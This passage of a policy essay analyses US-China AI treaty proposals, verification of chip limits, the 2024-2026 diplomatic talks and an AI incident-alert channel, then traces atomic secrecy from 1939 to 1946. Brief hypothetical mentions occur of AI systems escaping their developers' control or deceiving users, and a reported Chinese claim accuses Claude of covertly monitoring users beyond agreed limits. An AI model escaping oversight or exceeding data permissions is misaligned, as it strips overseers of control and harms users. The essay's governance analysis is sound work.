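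The paper also describes a slower path with three stages. First, the two presidents make a joint declaration and both countries begin tracking chips. Next, they set up secure channels and warn each other before major training runs, and in the third stage they adopt binding limits. Even the second stage needs some control at home, since Washington can't give notice of a training run it doesn't know about. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report the largest runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, and his own framework deals with models that are nearly ready for release. So although the full treaty puts the international deal first, the slower path is closer to developing domestic and international controls at the same time.

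### PauseAI's position

The campaign group PauseAI wants both national action and a treaty. PauseAI (2024) calls for a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It says individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", especially the United States, where nearly all the leading companies are. But PauseAI doesn't expect any country to give up its competitive advantage for long while others carry on, so it says a long pause must be global. It proposes a treaty signed by every UN member and an agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would approve large training runs and releases.

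PauseAI counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10¹² parameters, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is expected to have greater abilities. The compute test is now outdated, since DeepSeek-V3 took less than a third of that much compute to train. Only the test of expected abilities might have covered that model, and it requires the kind of forecast that MIRI considers unreliable.

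National action and a global pause are compatible if the national pause is short or other countries soon join it. The executive director of PauseAI US, speaking personally, has said that even a pause by one country would make the world safer, because its competitors would have no new frontier research to imitate.

### The argument from slack

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued in May 2025 that an early pause by one country could make a catastrophe more likely. He wrote in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum post *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* that the closer the race between countries is when AI becomes truly dangerous, the less slack there is for making it safe.

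Suppose American labs are eight months ahead of Chinese labs when they are about to build a system that might escape their control. They can spend most of that lead testing the system and still finish first. If they had paused for six months two years earlier, when models were less dangerous, they would have only two months of lead left.

Shulman compared this to nuclear weapons. He favoured treaties that reduce arsenals, but wouldn't have wanted NATO to destroy all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. He thought campaigners should ask for an agreement between states, with each state regulating its companies to match. He also warned them against intermediate goals that slightly improve the chance of a global deal but make things much worse if no deal is reached.

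He objects to slowing down early but accepts that governments should have the power to restrain their companies. Washington could therefore pass the laws a treaty needs, and even use them to require safety tests, without giving up much of its slack.

A forum user called Larks suggested three ways a pause by one country might not tighten the race. The other country might gain such a large lead that it had more slack than anyone had before. It might feel less rushed and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Larks recommended imagining that China had credibly paused alone, and asking how many of the reasons to welcome that would also apply to an American pause.

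Shulman thought the first two were possible but less likely. He saw some truth in the third, the fast-follower argument, but expected the gap to close anyway. He also expected the follower to slow mostly early on, when it matters less.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a lead lasts after the leader stops. The follower does some research of its own and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by copying. After the leader stops, the follower can still copy the leader's existing work, but there is less left to copy as the gap shrinks. If *u* is the ratio of the follower's copying to its own research when the leader stops, a lead of *m* months lasts *m*(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u* months.

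If half of the follower's progress comes from copying, *u* is 1 and a six-month lead lasts about eight months. For the lead to last a year, copying has to supply about 80 percent of that progress. Half was enough under the simpler formula used earlier for the fast-follower argument, which treats copying as ending when the leader stops. Gan's main example gives the leader a year, but he took that figure from the AI Futures Project and used it to calculate that copying would have to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

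So Larks is right that a fast follower gives the leader more time, and Shulman is right that the leader still loses slack. In Gan's model, the gap shrinks whenever the leader moves more slowly than the follower, even if the follower never overtakes. But saving the slack for the end is also risky. Gan found that two domestic rules that slow the leader late in the race made the leader's AI safer but raised the total risk of catastrophe, because the follower could catch up when both countries' systems were already very powerful.

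Gan also models what a treaty would add, assuming that a race between the two countries would carry an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause cuts this to 29 percent if only the leader pauses and 27 percent if both do, so a treaty adds little to a pause of that length. But a leader that pauses alone has to restart after a year or be overtaken, while a joint pause of two years cuts the risk to 7 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends once either country safely completes its most advanced system. If the other country keeps going after that, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79 percent. Although the numbers are only illustrations, the case for a treaty seems strongest for people who want a long pause.

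### Whether anyone could check

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements, including the MIRI draft, and divide enforcement into three tasks for inspectors: keeping monitored chips from doing banned work, bringing new chips under control, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They think the first two are feasible, because a monitored data centre can be switched off and only a few companies can make advanced chips. Finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as violations require less computing.

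Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group that had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch had matched only 15 percent of the total to particular buildings, though it used public sources and looked only for large buildings. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues agree that clusters of 1,000 chips might be hard to find, and that clusters of fewer than 100 may be very hard to find.

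Monitoring would start at 16 chips, but a satellite can reliably find only clusters of 10,000 or more. If 16 H100s take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 10,000 of them take a little over a day. They would pass PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ in 12 days and reach 10²⁶ in about four months. A government that hid one such cluster could break the treaty repeatedly.

The problem should shrink with time if inspectors control all new chips, because AI chips typically last only a few years. Intelligence agencies, sales records and whistleblowers would also find clusters that satellites miss. But the draft seriously weakens its strongest tool against cheating, the inspection of suspected sites, by requiring the consent of the whole Executive Council. If Washington suspected Beijing, Beijing could refuse. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have denied the great powers a veto over punishments for nuclear violations.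 The MIRI draft relies instead on each country's own intelligence agencies, and each side would promise not to obstruct the other's satellites and other sensors.

Checking what chips are doing, or what researchers are thinking about, would be harder still. Scher and colleagues think it could take two to five years to develop chips that reliably report their own use even when a state is determined to cheat. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and any chips they couldn't check would have to be switched off. A summary of Scher's 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that some of the methods may not be feasible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could guide evaders.

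Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a country stays honest if it has a 32 percent chance of being caught in time, because if caught it would lose the benefits of cooperation and end up in a race. But at that rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, and a government that thinks a single success could end the world probably wouldn't accept that risk.

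The task also gets harder during a pause. Gan assumes that each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. The other side therefore has less time to respond and must pay for closer monitoring. In the example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost 32 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, neither country would join.

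The MIRI draft partly addresses this problem by letting the council cap AI chip production. A cap would slow the growth that shortens the agreement's life, but it would be one more thing to negotiate and enforce.

### If the treaty comes too late, or never

The first treaty to cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear arsenals, START I, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Long talks alone wouldn't use up the American lead in AI, which is at most about eight months by current estimates. The lead would shrink if American labs slowed down in the meantime, but a strict treaty-first plan doesn't ask them to. The main danger of delay is that someone builds a dangerous system before the treaty is ready. Delay also makes the treaty harder to enforce, since there will be more chips to find and better methods for using them.

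Beijing may also refuse. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect both to act once their leaders understand the risk, and the plan depends on their doing so.

The draft offers China a lot. By its own account, it would give up the American technological lead, and it would normally approve sales of AI chips between members if the chips went into monitored facilities. Amodei's plan would keep the export controls. But a treaty that ended both the American lead and the chip controls would be harder to pass in Washington.

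If China refused, a plan that delayed restraint until the treaty would leave American labs racing as before. PauseAI's approach would leave at least a national rule in place, which could be a benefit or, if Shulman is right about slack, a drawback.

### A later pause or a simpler limit

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the most prominent treaty-first proposal of 2026, allows much more AI development than the MIRI draft. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI reach the level of the best human experts, pause development there in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. The plan also aims to spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

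Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the scenario a wish list, not a prediction. Semafor reports that some accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, reject the premise that superintelligence is so dangerous. Even people who accept that premise should worry about the length of the pause. Five years is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. By 2035, existing models would also be able to do advanced research, so inspectors would have to monitor both their use and the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier partly for this reason.

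A cruder limit might be easier to agree on and check. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, the investor Albert Wenger proposes that the two countries limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. He argues that self-improving AI will need enormous amounts of new computing power, so even a coarse limit would delay it significantly. Other countries could join later and might be allowed to build more. Each side would declare its largest sites and accept inspections, much as countries do with nuclear facilities. A one-gigawatt data centre uses 100 times as much power as the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, so it would be very hard to hide.

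This would also require much less domestic control than the MIRI draft. Governments already decide who may build a data centre and connect it to the grid, and they wouldn't need to inspect training code or interview researchers. American developers wouldn't need a pact among themselves, since the limit would apply to all of them.

A cap on new construction is simple, but it would slow AI development less because labs could still fill existing buildings with better chips and improve their methods. If methods alone become three times as efficient each year, a lab with a fixed amount of computing power could do the equivalent of three times as much training each year. An equal cap would also preserve America's advantage in computing power, so China would probably demand a larger allowance. But the two governments could adopt such a cap while still arguing about how to inspect chips, and it would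 give them practice in checking each other's promises.

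## Talks between Washington and Beijing, 2024 to 2026

The two governments have agreed on far less than any of these drafts contains, but they did talk without waiting for a pact among American developers or a law from Congress. Between May 2024 and November 2026, AI was on the agenda at two meetings of officials and four of presidents.

The public record of these meetings contains no signed agreement on AI. It consists of announcements, some of which only one government has made.

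| Occasion | Result on AI | Who has vouched for it |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Both governments, in separate accounts |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in nearly the same words |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A plan for new talks on AI safety | Both, in practice, since the talks took place |
| New York, September 2026 | A first session, and an American proposal for alerts | Both for the session, Washington for the proposal |
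| Washington, September 2026 | A continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents | Both governments, in separate lists |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | An expected exchange of methods for testing models | Washington only |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Washington only |

### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI, as Biden and Xi had promised in California six months earlier. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who has since testified to the Senate for Anthropic, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese side, led by a senior foreign ministry official, objected to American restrictions on AI technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

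In a January 2024 paper for the Brookings Institution, Graham Webster and Ryan Hass advised the two governments to take up military uses of AI and stick to what they could achieve. The Lima statement fits that advice. It is the best-documented result of the period, but neither side gave up much to reach it. The United States had already promised, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human "in the loop" in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and had then pressed China and Russia to make the same promise. Washington had therefore settled its own position first, though not with its companies, and Beijing matched it two years later.

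### From Beijing to the White House

In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. The former officials Chow cites argued that the talks would show Washington where China was advancing and where it was vulnerable. Talks for this purpose would not require trust in the Chinese government or a pact among American labs, but they would also show Chinese officials where the United States was vulnerable.

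Most suggestions for the agenda were just as modest. The Center for American Progress wanted the governments to compare the tests and restrictions they already use, and MacCarthy wanted them to begin by exchanging information about risks. Experts from both countries were already doing some of this unofficially. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of "track two" dialogues at think tanks and universities, in which participants do not represent their governments. They can try out ideas that an official could not raise without seeming to commit a government, but they can't promise anything.

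The first official session took place in New York in the third week of September, during trade talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". A few days later China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within the trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

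Responsibility for the AI talks had thus moved from the diplomats and security officials who met in Geneva to the people who negotiate tariffs. This helps because the trade teams meet often and have their presidents' attention, but it also exposes the AI talks to disputes about other things. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A fight over its renewal could delay the AI talks too.

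Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the day of the main talks, Trump wrote that "super intelligence" would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*, 2026). He did not want new limits on AI, and the visit produced none.

The visit did produce the dialogue and the alert channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. The two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. One small difference, in the name for the technology, shows how separately the governments wrote them. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White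 House announcement that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it AI throughout and places it seventh of eight items.

The Chinese and American militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, though an AI incident that looked like an attack might require both. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs but reported that analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

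### The speech of 10 November and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September lists had mentioned risks, benefits and incidents, but not testing. Such an exchange would come close to what the Center for American Progress had proposed, and it would give each government some idea of what the other demands of its own developers. Bessent also warned that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

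Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, which he counted among the trip's main achievements. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's general call for human control and for more communication about AI safety, but does not mention an agreement on military AI or an exchange of testing methods.

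Bessent's descriptions of the military promise do not quite match. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. The first version would cover a warship's automatic defences against missiles, while the others probably would not. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, since an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in bulk is involved but may not be in control. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the promise would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

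Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Xi met Trump anyway and called for more communication on AI. Beijing is evidently willing to talk about incidents without first getting relief from chip controls. The talks have not covered the much harder question of whether it would accept limits on AI development while the controls remain.

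### Beijing's two conditions

Beijing's patience in November is surprising given a commentary published that summer. On 30 August 2026 Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster China Central Television, posted a commentary titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". It set two conditions for AI talks with the United States, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

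The first was for all the participating countries to jointly separate "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition". The second was that the United States must prove, before any "substantive" discussions, that its own AI companies are subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. The writers complained that Washington had "repeatedly retreated" from guarding the security boundaries around AI. They accused Anthropic's Claude of covertly monitoring users and overstepping the limits on their data. In their view, the "control" America proposed was an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies.

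The first condition would be the harder one for Washington to meet. A model that can find flaws in software is both a product and a weapon, and both governments treat it that way. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials fear an attack with Anthropic's Mythos and also ask why Anthropic denies China normal use of it. Bessent told CNBC that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which makes winning the competition a security measure. If the two countries had to draw the line between security and competition jointly, Beijing would gain a say in where chip controls fall, and no American administration is likely to grant it that.

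The second condition is easier to defend in principle. Few governments would accept safety rules from a country that exempted its own companies, and Washington would surely demand the same proof from Beijing. But Bloomberg's account of the post includes no matching offer to prove that Chinese rules bind Chinese companies. It is also unclear what would count as proof. The evidence the Center for American Progress offered came from the states, but Beijing would be making any deal with the federal government, whose framework is secret and voluntary.

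### Whether the account speaks for Beijing

Bloomberg describes Yuyuantantian as an account that often signals official policy thinking, and its record in earlier disputes supports this. On 1 May 2025 it wrote that Washington had approached Beijing through several channels to discuss tariffs. China's commerce ministry said the next day that it was assessing an American approach, and trade talks began in Geneva about a week later. That August the account called Nvidia's H20 chip unsafe, less than two weeks after the country's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain the chip's alleged security risks.

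A post like this is therefore good evidence of what Chinese officials are thinking and would like Americans to hear, but much weaker evidence of what they will insist on. No ministry signed Yuyuantantian's conditions, so none has to retract them if Beijing changes its mind. Beijing would lose almost nothing by abandoning them, unlike Schelling's house buyer, who would lose his bet.

It seems to have done so quickly. Chinese officials held the first AI session in New York three weeks after the post, and Xi agreed to the alert channel within another week. Washington did nothing in that time to bind its companies, and even the White House accord came only after Xi had left.

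Beijing may have dropped the demand, or it may not regard an exchange of views as "substantive". Either way, the condition did not stop the two governments from talking about AI, though some American advocates of domestic rules might have hoped to argue that it would. The word "substantive" leaves Beijing free to bring the demand back if Washington ever proposes limits on training, when Washington's control over American companies would matter far more.

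### Each waiting for the other

The second condition in Yuyuantantian's post was that America have rules before serious talks with China. Bessent set nearly the opposite condition in September when he said that America cannot pause because the Chinese won't. Trump has also resisted a slowdown because he says it would help China catch up, Sedensky reports. If both governments meant exactly this and refused to move at the same time, neither American restraint nor serious talks could begin.

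Yuyuantantian asked for rules on safety, disclosure and audits, whereas Bessent ruled out a pause. These positions conflict only if Beijing really wants American labs to slow down. Congress could require every large developer to undergo independent audits without slowing training much, which would meet much of the Chinese demand without the pause that Bessent says is impossible.

Even on a slowdown, two countries that each refuse to go first can still act together, which is the case for parallel tracks. The United States would only have to offer to slow its developers by a stated amount if China verifiably does the same. Bessent's statement was a prediction about China, so it gave Beijing no offer to accept. A conditional offer would test his prediction, and if Beijing refused, the administration would have much better evidence for its view than it has now.

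The administration has shown little interest in a mutual slowdown. The Straits Times reports that Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That goal is a reason to refuse a mutual slowdown as well as a unilateral one, unless the deal preserves the American lead. So China's refusal to pause, which nobody has tested, may not be what is stopping the administration.

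### Leaving it to the labs

A looser arrangement would require less of both governments. Labs in the United States and China would regulate themselves and share information about dangers they find. This would extend to China the approach Trump took with the American companies in the September accord. It has some appeal because the labs are usually the first to know when a model misbehaves and best understand why.

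This could work for general knowledge about safety. Labs already publish many of their testing methods, and a lab loses little by sharing a better way to check whether a model will deceive its users. Sharing information about particular failures is riskier, because a lab that reports a new way around its safeguards also tells the recipient how to attack its model. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to access Claude, so it would be unlikely to send Alibaba a description of Claude's weaknesses.

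Chinese labs also face a legal obstacle to sharing safety information. Under rules in force since September 2021, companies in China must report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid anyone to share information about undisclosed flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. A Chinese lab that discovered a dangerous weakness common to many models would therefore have to tell its government first, and might not be able to tell American labs. American labs face a different legal risk, since anyone suing them could use the incident reports they share as evidence.

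Self-policing also does nothing about the race. If a lab has to disclose only what it chooses, its rivals cannot know what it has left out, and they would be foolish to slow down based on its reports. The labs could add technical detail to a government channel, but they couldn't replace it.

### What the alert channel still lacks

Some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", according to Berkowitz. The 1963 hotline was a teleprinter link, and the agreement that created it let each leader decide when to use it. Washington and Moscow added more specific commitments slowly. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war, and the country that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless. In 1987 they agreed to set up permanent centres for exchanging such notices.

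The AI channel has no published equivalent of the 1971 or 1987 agreements. Neither government has said what kinds of incident would justify an alert. Without a threshold, each will report only the incidents it benefits from reporting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sending an alert would do Washington 10 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, while a false belief in Beijing that America had attacked it would do 100. If an alert would prevent that mistake, Washington gains by sending one only when the chance of the mistake is above 10 percent. Washington would then probably report a swarm of American AI agents that broke into Chinese servers, but not a model that tried and failed to escape from its developer's computers, because Beijing would never see the attempt. A voluntary channel would therefore be biased toward incidents that might look like attacks, and would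 leave out many of those that show whether developers are losing control of their models.

Washington also can't alert Beijing to incidents it doesn't know about. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the reports go to the state. The FRONTIER Act would send such reports to the federal government too, but Congress has not passed it. Chinese companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours since November 2025, although those rules may not cover a model that misbehaves inside a lab. The two governments could agree to the channel without a domestic law requiring reports to Washington, but such a law would help, because an American duty to send prompt alerts would mean little if the labs could keep incidents to themselves.

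EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements also do not identify who would staff the channel. The Treasury and the vice premier's trade team negotiated it, but neither is an obvious recipient for an urgent overnight message about a computer intrusion. CAISI has staff who can assess a model, and the National Security Agency has staff who can trace an attack. China would have to choose among its own ministries. Bloomberg reports that in July Chinese officials were still seeking clarity on the agenda, partly to decide whom to send to the talks.

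The governments also have not said what either side must do once an alert arrives. An agreement could require the sender to shut the model down, keep the records of what it did and answer questions within a fixed time, and require the receiver to acknowledge the message and not retaliate while the sender investigates. Without such duties, the receiver doesn't even have to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers over an existing line, and China declined.

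Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce. They could also settle the threshold, the offices and the duties there without addressing the pace of AI development or asking American labs to agree with one another.

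## Atomic energy, 1939 to 1946: scientists' secrecy, an American law and a failed plan

The United States and China are still talking, so it is too early to say whether the order of domestic and international steps will matter. Atomic energy is an older case with a known outcome. In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep a dangerous discovery from being published before any government took much interest in it. In 1946 the United States passed a law that put atomic energy under a single federal agency, while American diplomats were asking the Soviet Union to help place the field under international control through a new agency.

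### A pact among physicists

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons that split more atoms. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about chain reactions in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew of an element in which one could happen. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next. In 1935 Szilard proposed that researchers share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected many people to think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he was then considering.

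In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard about fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons. If uranium released enough new neutrons to keep a reaction going, a bomb might be possible, and Szilard did not want Germany to read about it in a journal. He approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative. Fermi wanted to play down the chain reaction as unlikely, while Szilard wanted to assume it would work and take precautions.

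On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was the only other one close to learning whether fission releases neutrons. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he told Joliot-Curie nobody should publish if it did. By Weart's account, Szilard's letter was vaguer. He suggested that perhaps someone should take steps to prevent publication, and promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on any. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris and mentioned his own work on fission, but not secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

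Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, argued for holding the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to wait. When they heard about the French article, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which was the crucial number.

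On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose a scheme. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a team at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future results. Niels Bohr doubted that the secret could be kept but went along. The organisers also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

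### Why the French published

Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he didn't believe every laboratory would keep to such an unusual pact. As far as he knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have convinced him. If others published first, his team might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. The French also doubted that papers passing between four countries could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union.

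A mistake in the press made things worse. In February an American news agency had reported that the Carnegie team had seen neutrons coming from uranium. These were a harmless by-product, too few to sustain a chain reaction, but in March the agency described the French discovery as a confirmation of the American one. To the French scientists, it looked as if the Americans wanted silence about something they had already announced. Szilard explained the error and asked again, but Joliot-Curie answered that he would publish.

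On 7 April the French sent *Nature* the article Szilard had tried to stop, which estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and one in Britain warned his government. The article thus helped start official research in both countries.

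Joliot-Curie's refusal to keep his results secret had been enough on its own to break the pact. Szilard thought the others should stay silent anyway, since they would know Joliot-Curie's results while he didn't know theirs, and he would then have to join them. Nobody tested this idea, because George Pegram, the senior physicist whom Fermi and Szilard had asked to decide, concluded that secrecy was hopeless.

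Weart thinks the pact came "within an inch of success". That seems generous, since the Germans had discovered fission and were never going to join. But few laboratories had both the equipment and the interest to measure the neutrons, so French agreement might have gained some time.

### Secrecy at home

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States kept publishing. Szilard hoped that Washington would intervene. The government had set up a committee on uranium at his and Albert Einstein's urging, but it did very little. In April 1940 an admiral at one of the committee's meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves, much as David Sacks would later tell AI companies to slow down without waiting for the government.

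Szilard held back his own paper on how a reactor would work. He also asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for reactors. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram had changed his mind about secrecy and also asked him not to publish. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

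This informal system did not catch every sensitive paper. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new bomb material, later named plutonium. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed an article by two Berkeley physicists describing the first step of the same process. The two hadn't seen how their work related to fission, and they had broken no promise by publishing it.

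Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, found a better method. He wrote to the editors of scientific journals and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group released the harmless papers and circulated the rest to a few people who needed them. Authors whose papers were withheld would get credit later, with the original date. Within weeks all American fission research was being censored, though no official had ordered it.

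Breit succeeded partly because France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such plan six months earlier. Breit also needed only a few editors to agree, whereas Szilard had needed agreement from every laboratory in four countries. And Breit asked for less than a slowdown would, because American physicists stopped publishing for a while but continued their research. Each result they withheld helped their country stay ahead. His success is therefore a poor guide to whether rival AI labs could keep to a joint slowdown, in which they would lose time and money.

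### What the silence revealed

Soviet physicists were outside the arrangement, but one of them, Georgy Flerov, noticed it. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron hitting it. While serving in the Red Army, he read some foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart the nuclear research that the war had interrupted.

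Others besides Flerov may have drawn this conclusion. Ptak, a bookseller who blogs about the history of science, quotes Igor Golovin, a Soviet physicist who worked on the bomb project. Golovin said the lack of an American response to Flerov's discovery was "one of the foundations" of the Soviet belief that America was building a bomb.

Spies told Moscow much more. According to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), an agent in London confirmed in September 1941, seven months before Flerov's letter, that Britain had decided to build a bomb. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg attribute the Kremlin's new interest in nuclear science to such reports. Stalin began a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thinks it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference.

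The missing articles were therefore at most a confirmation, but Moscow could notice the gap without effort. Flerov could infer from it that a project existed, but not how to build a bomb, just as Fermi's silence on carbon left the Germans with their mistake. If American AI labs agreed to stop publishing a promising line of research, Chinese labs would probably notice too.

### The American plan of 1946

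In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of the wartime research effort, expected the American and British lead on the atomic bomb to last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only an international agreement could provide security after that. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on controlling atomic energy. Two months later a board of advisers to the State Department drew up the basis of an American proposal. Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues (1946), in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own all uranium stocks, dangerous plants and bomb material. They considered a simple ban unrealistic and did not think inspectors could make one work. They warned that the danger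 of atomic war would be very great as long as nations "or their subjects" competed in this field. If the Authority were the only legal owner, any dangerous plant it did not own would be proof of a violation.

The board also thought that some steps had to come early for practical reasons, above all control of uranium and thorium, without which the Authority could do little else. It considered the timing of most other steps, including when the United States would give up its bombs and plants, a matter for negotiation. The board believed this timing might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether the plan worked.

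The board assured Americans that if the plan collapsed at any point during the transition, the United States would still be in a favourable position because most of the facilities would be on its soil. This assurance helped the case for the plan in Washington but hurt it in Moscow.

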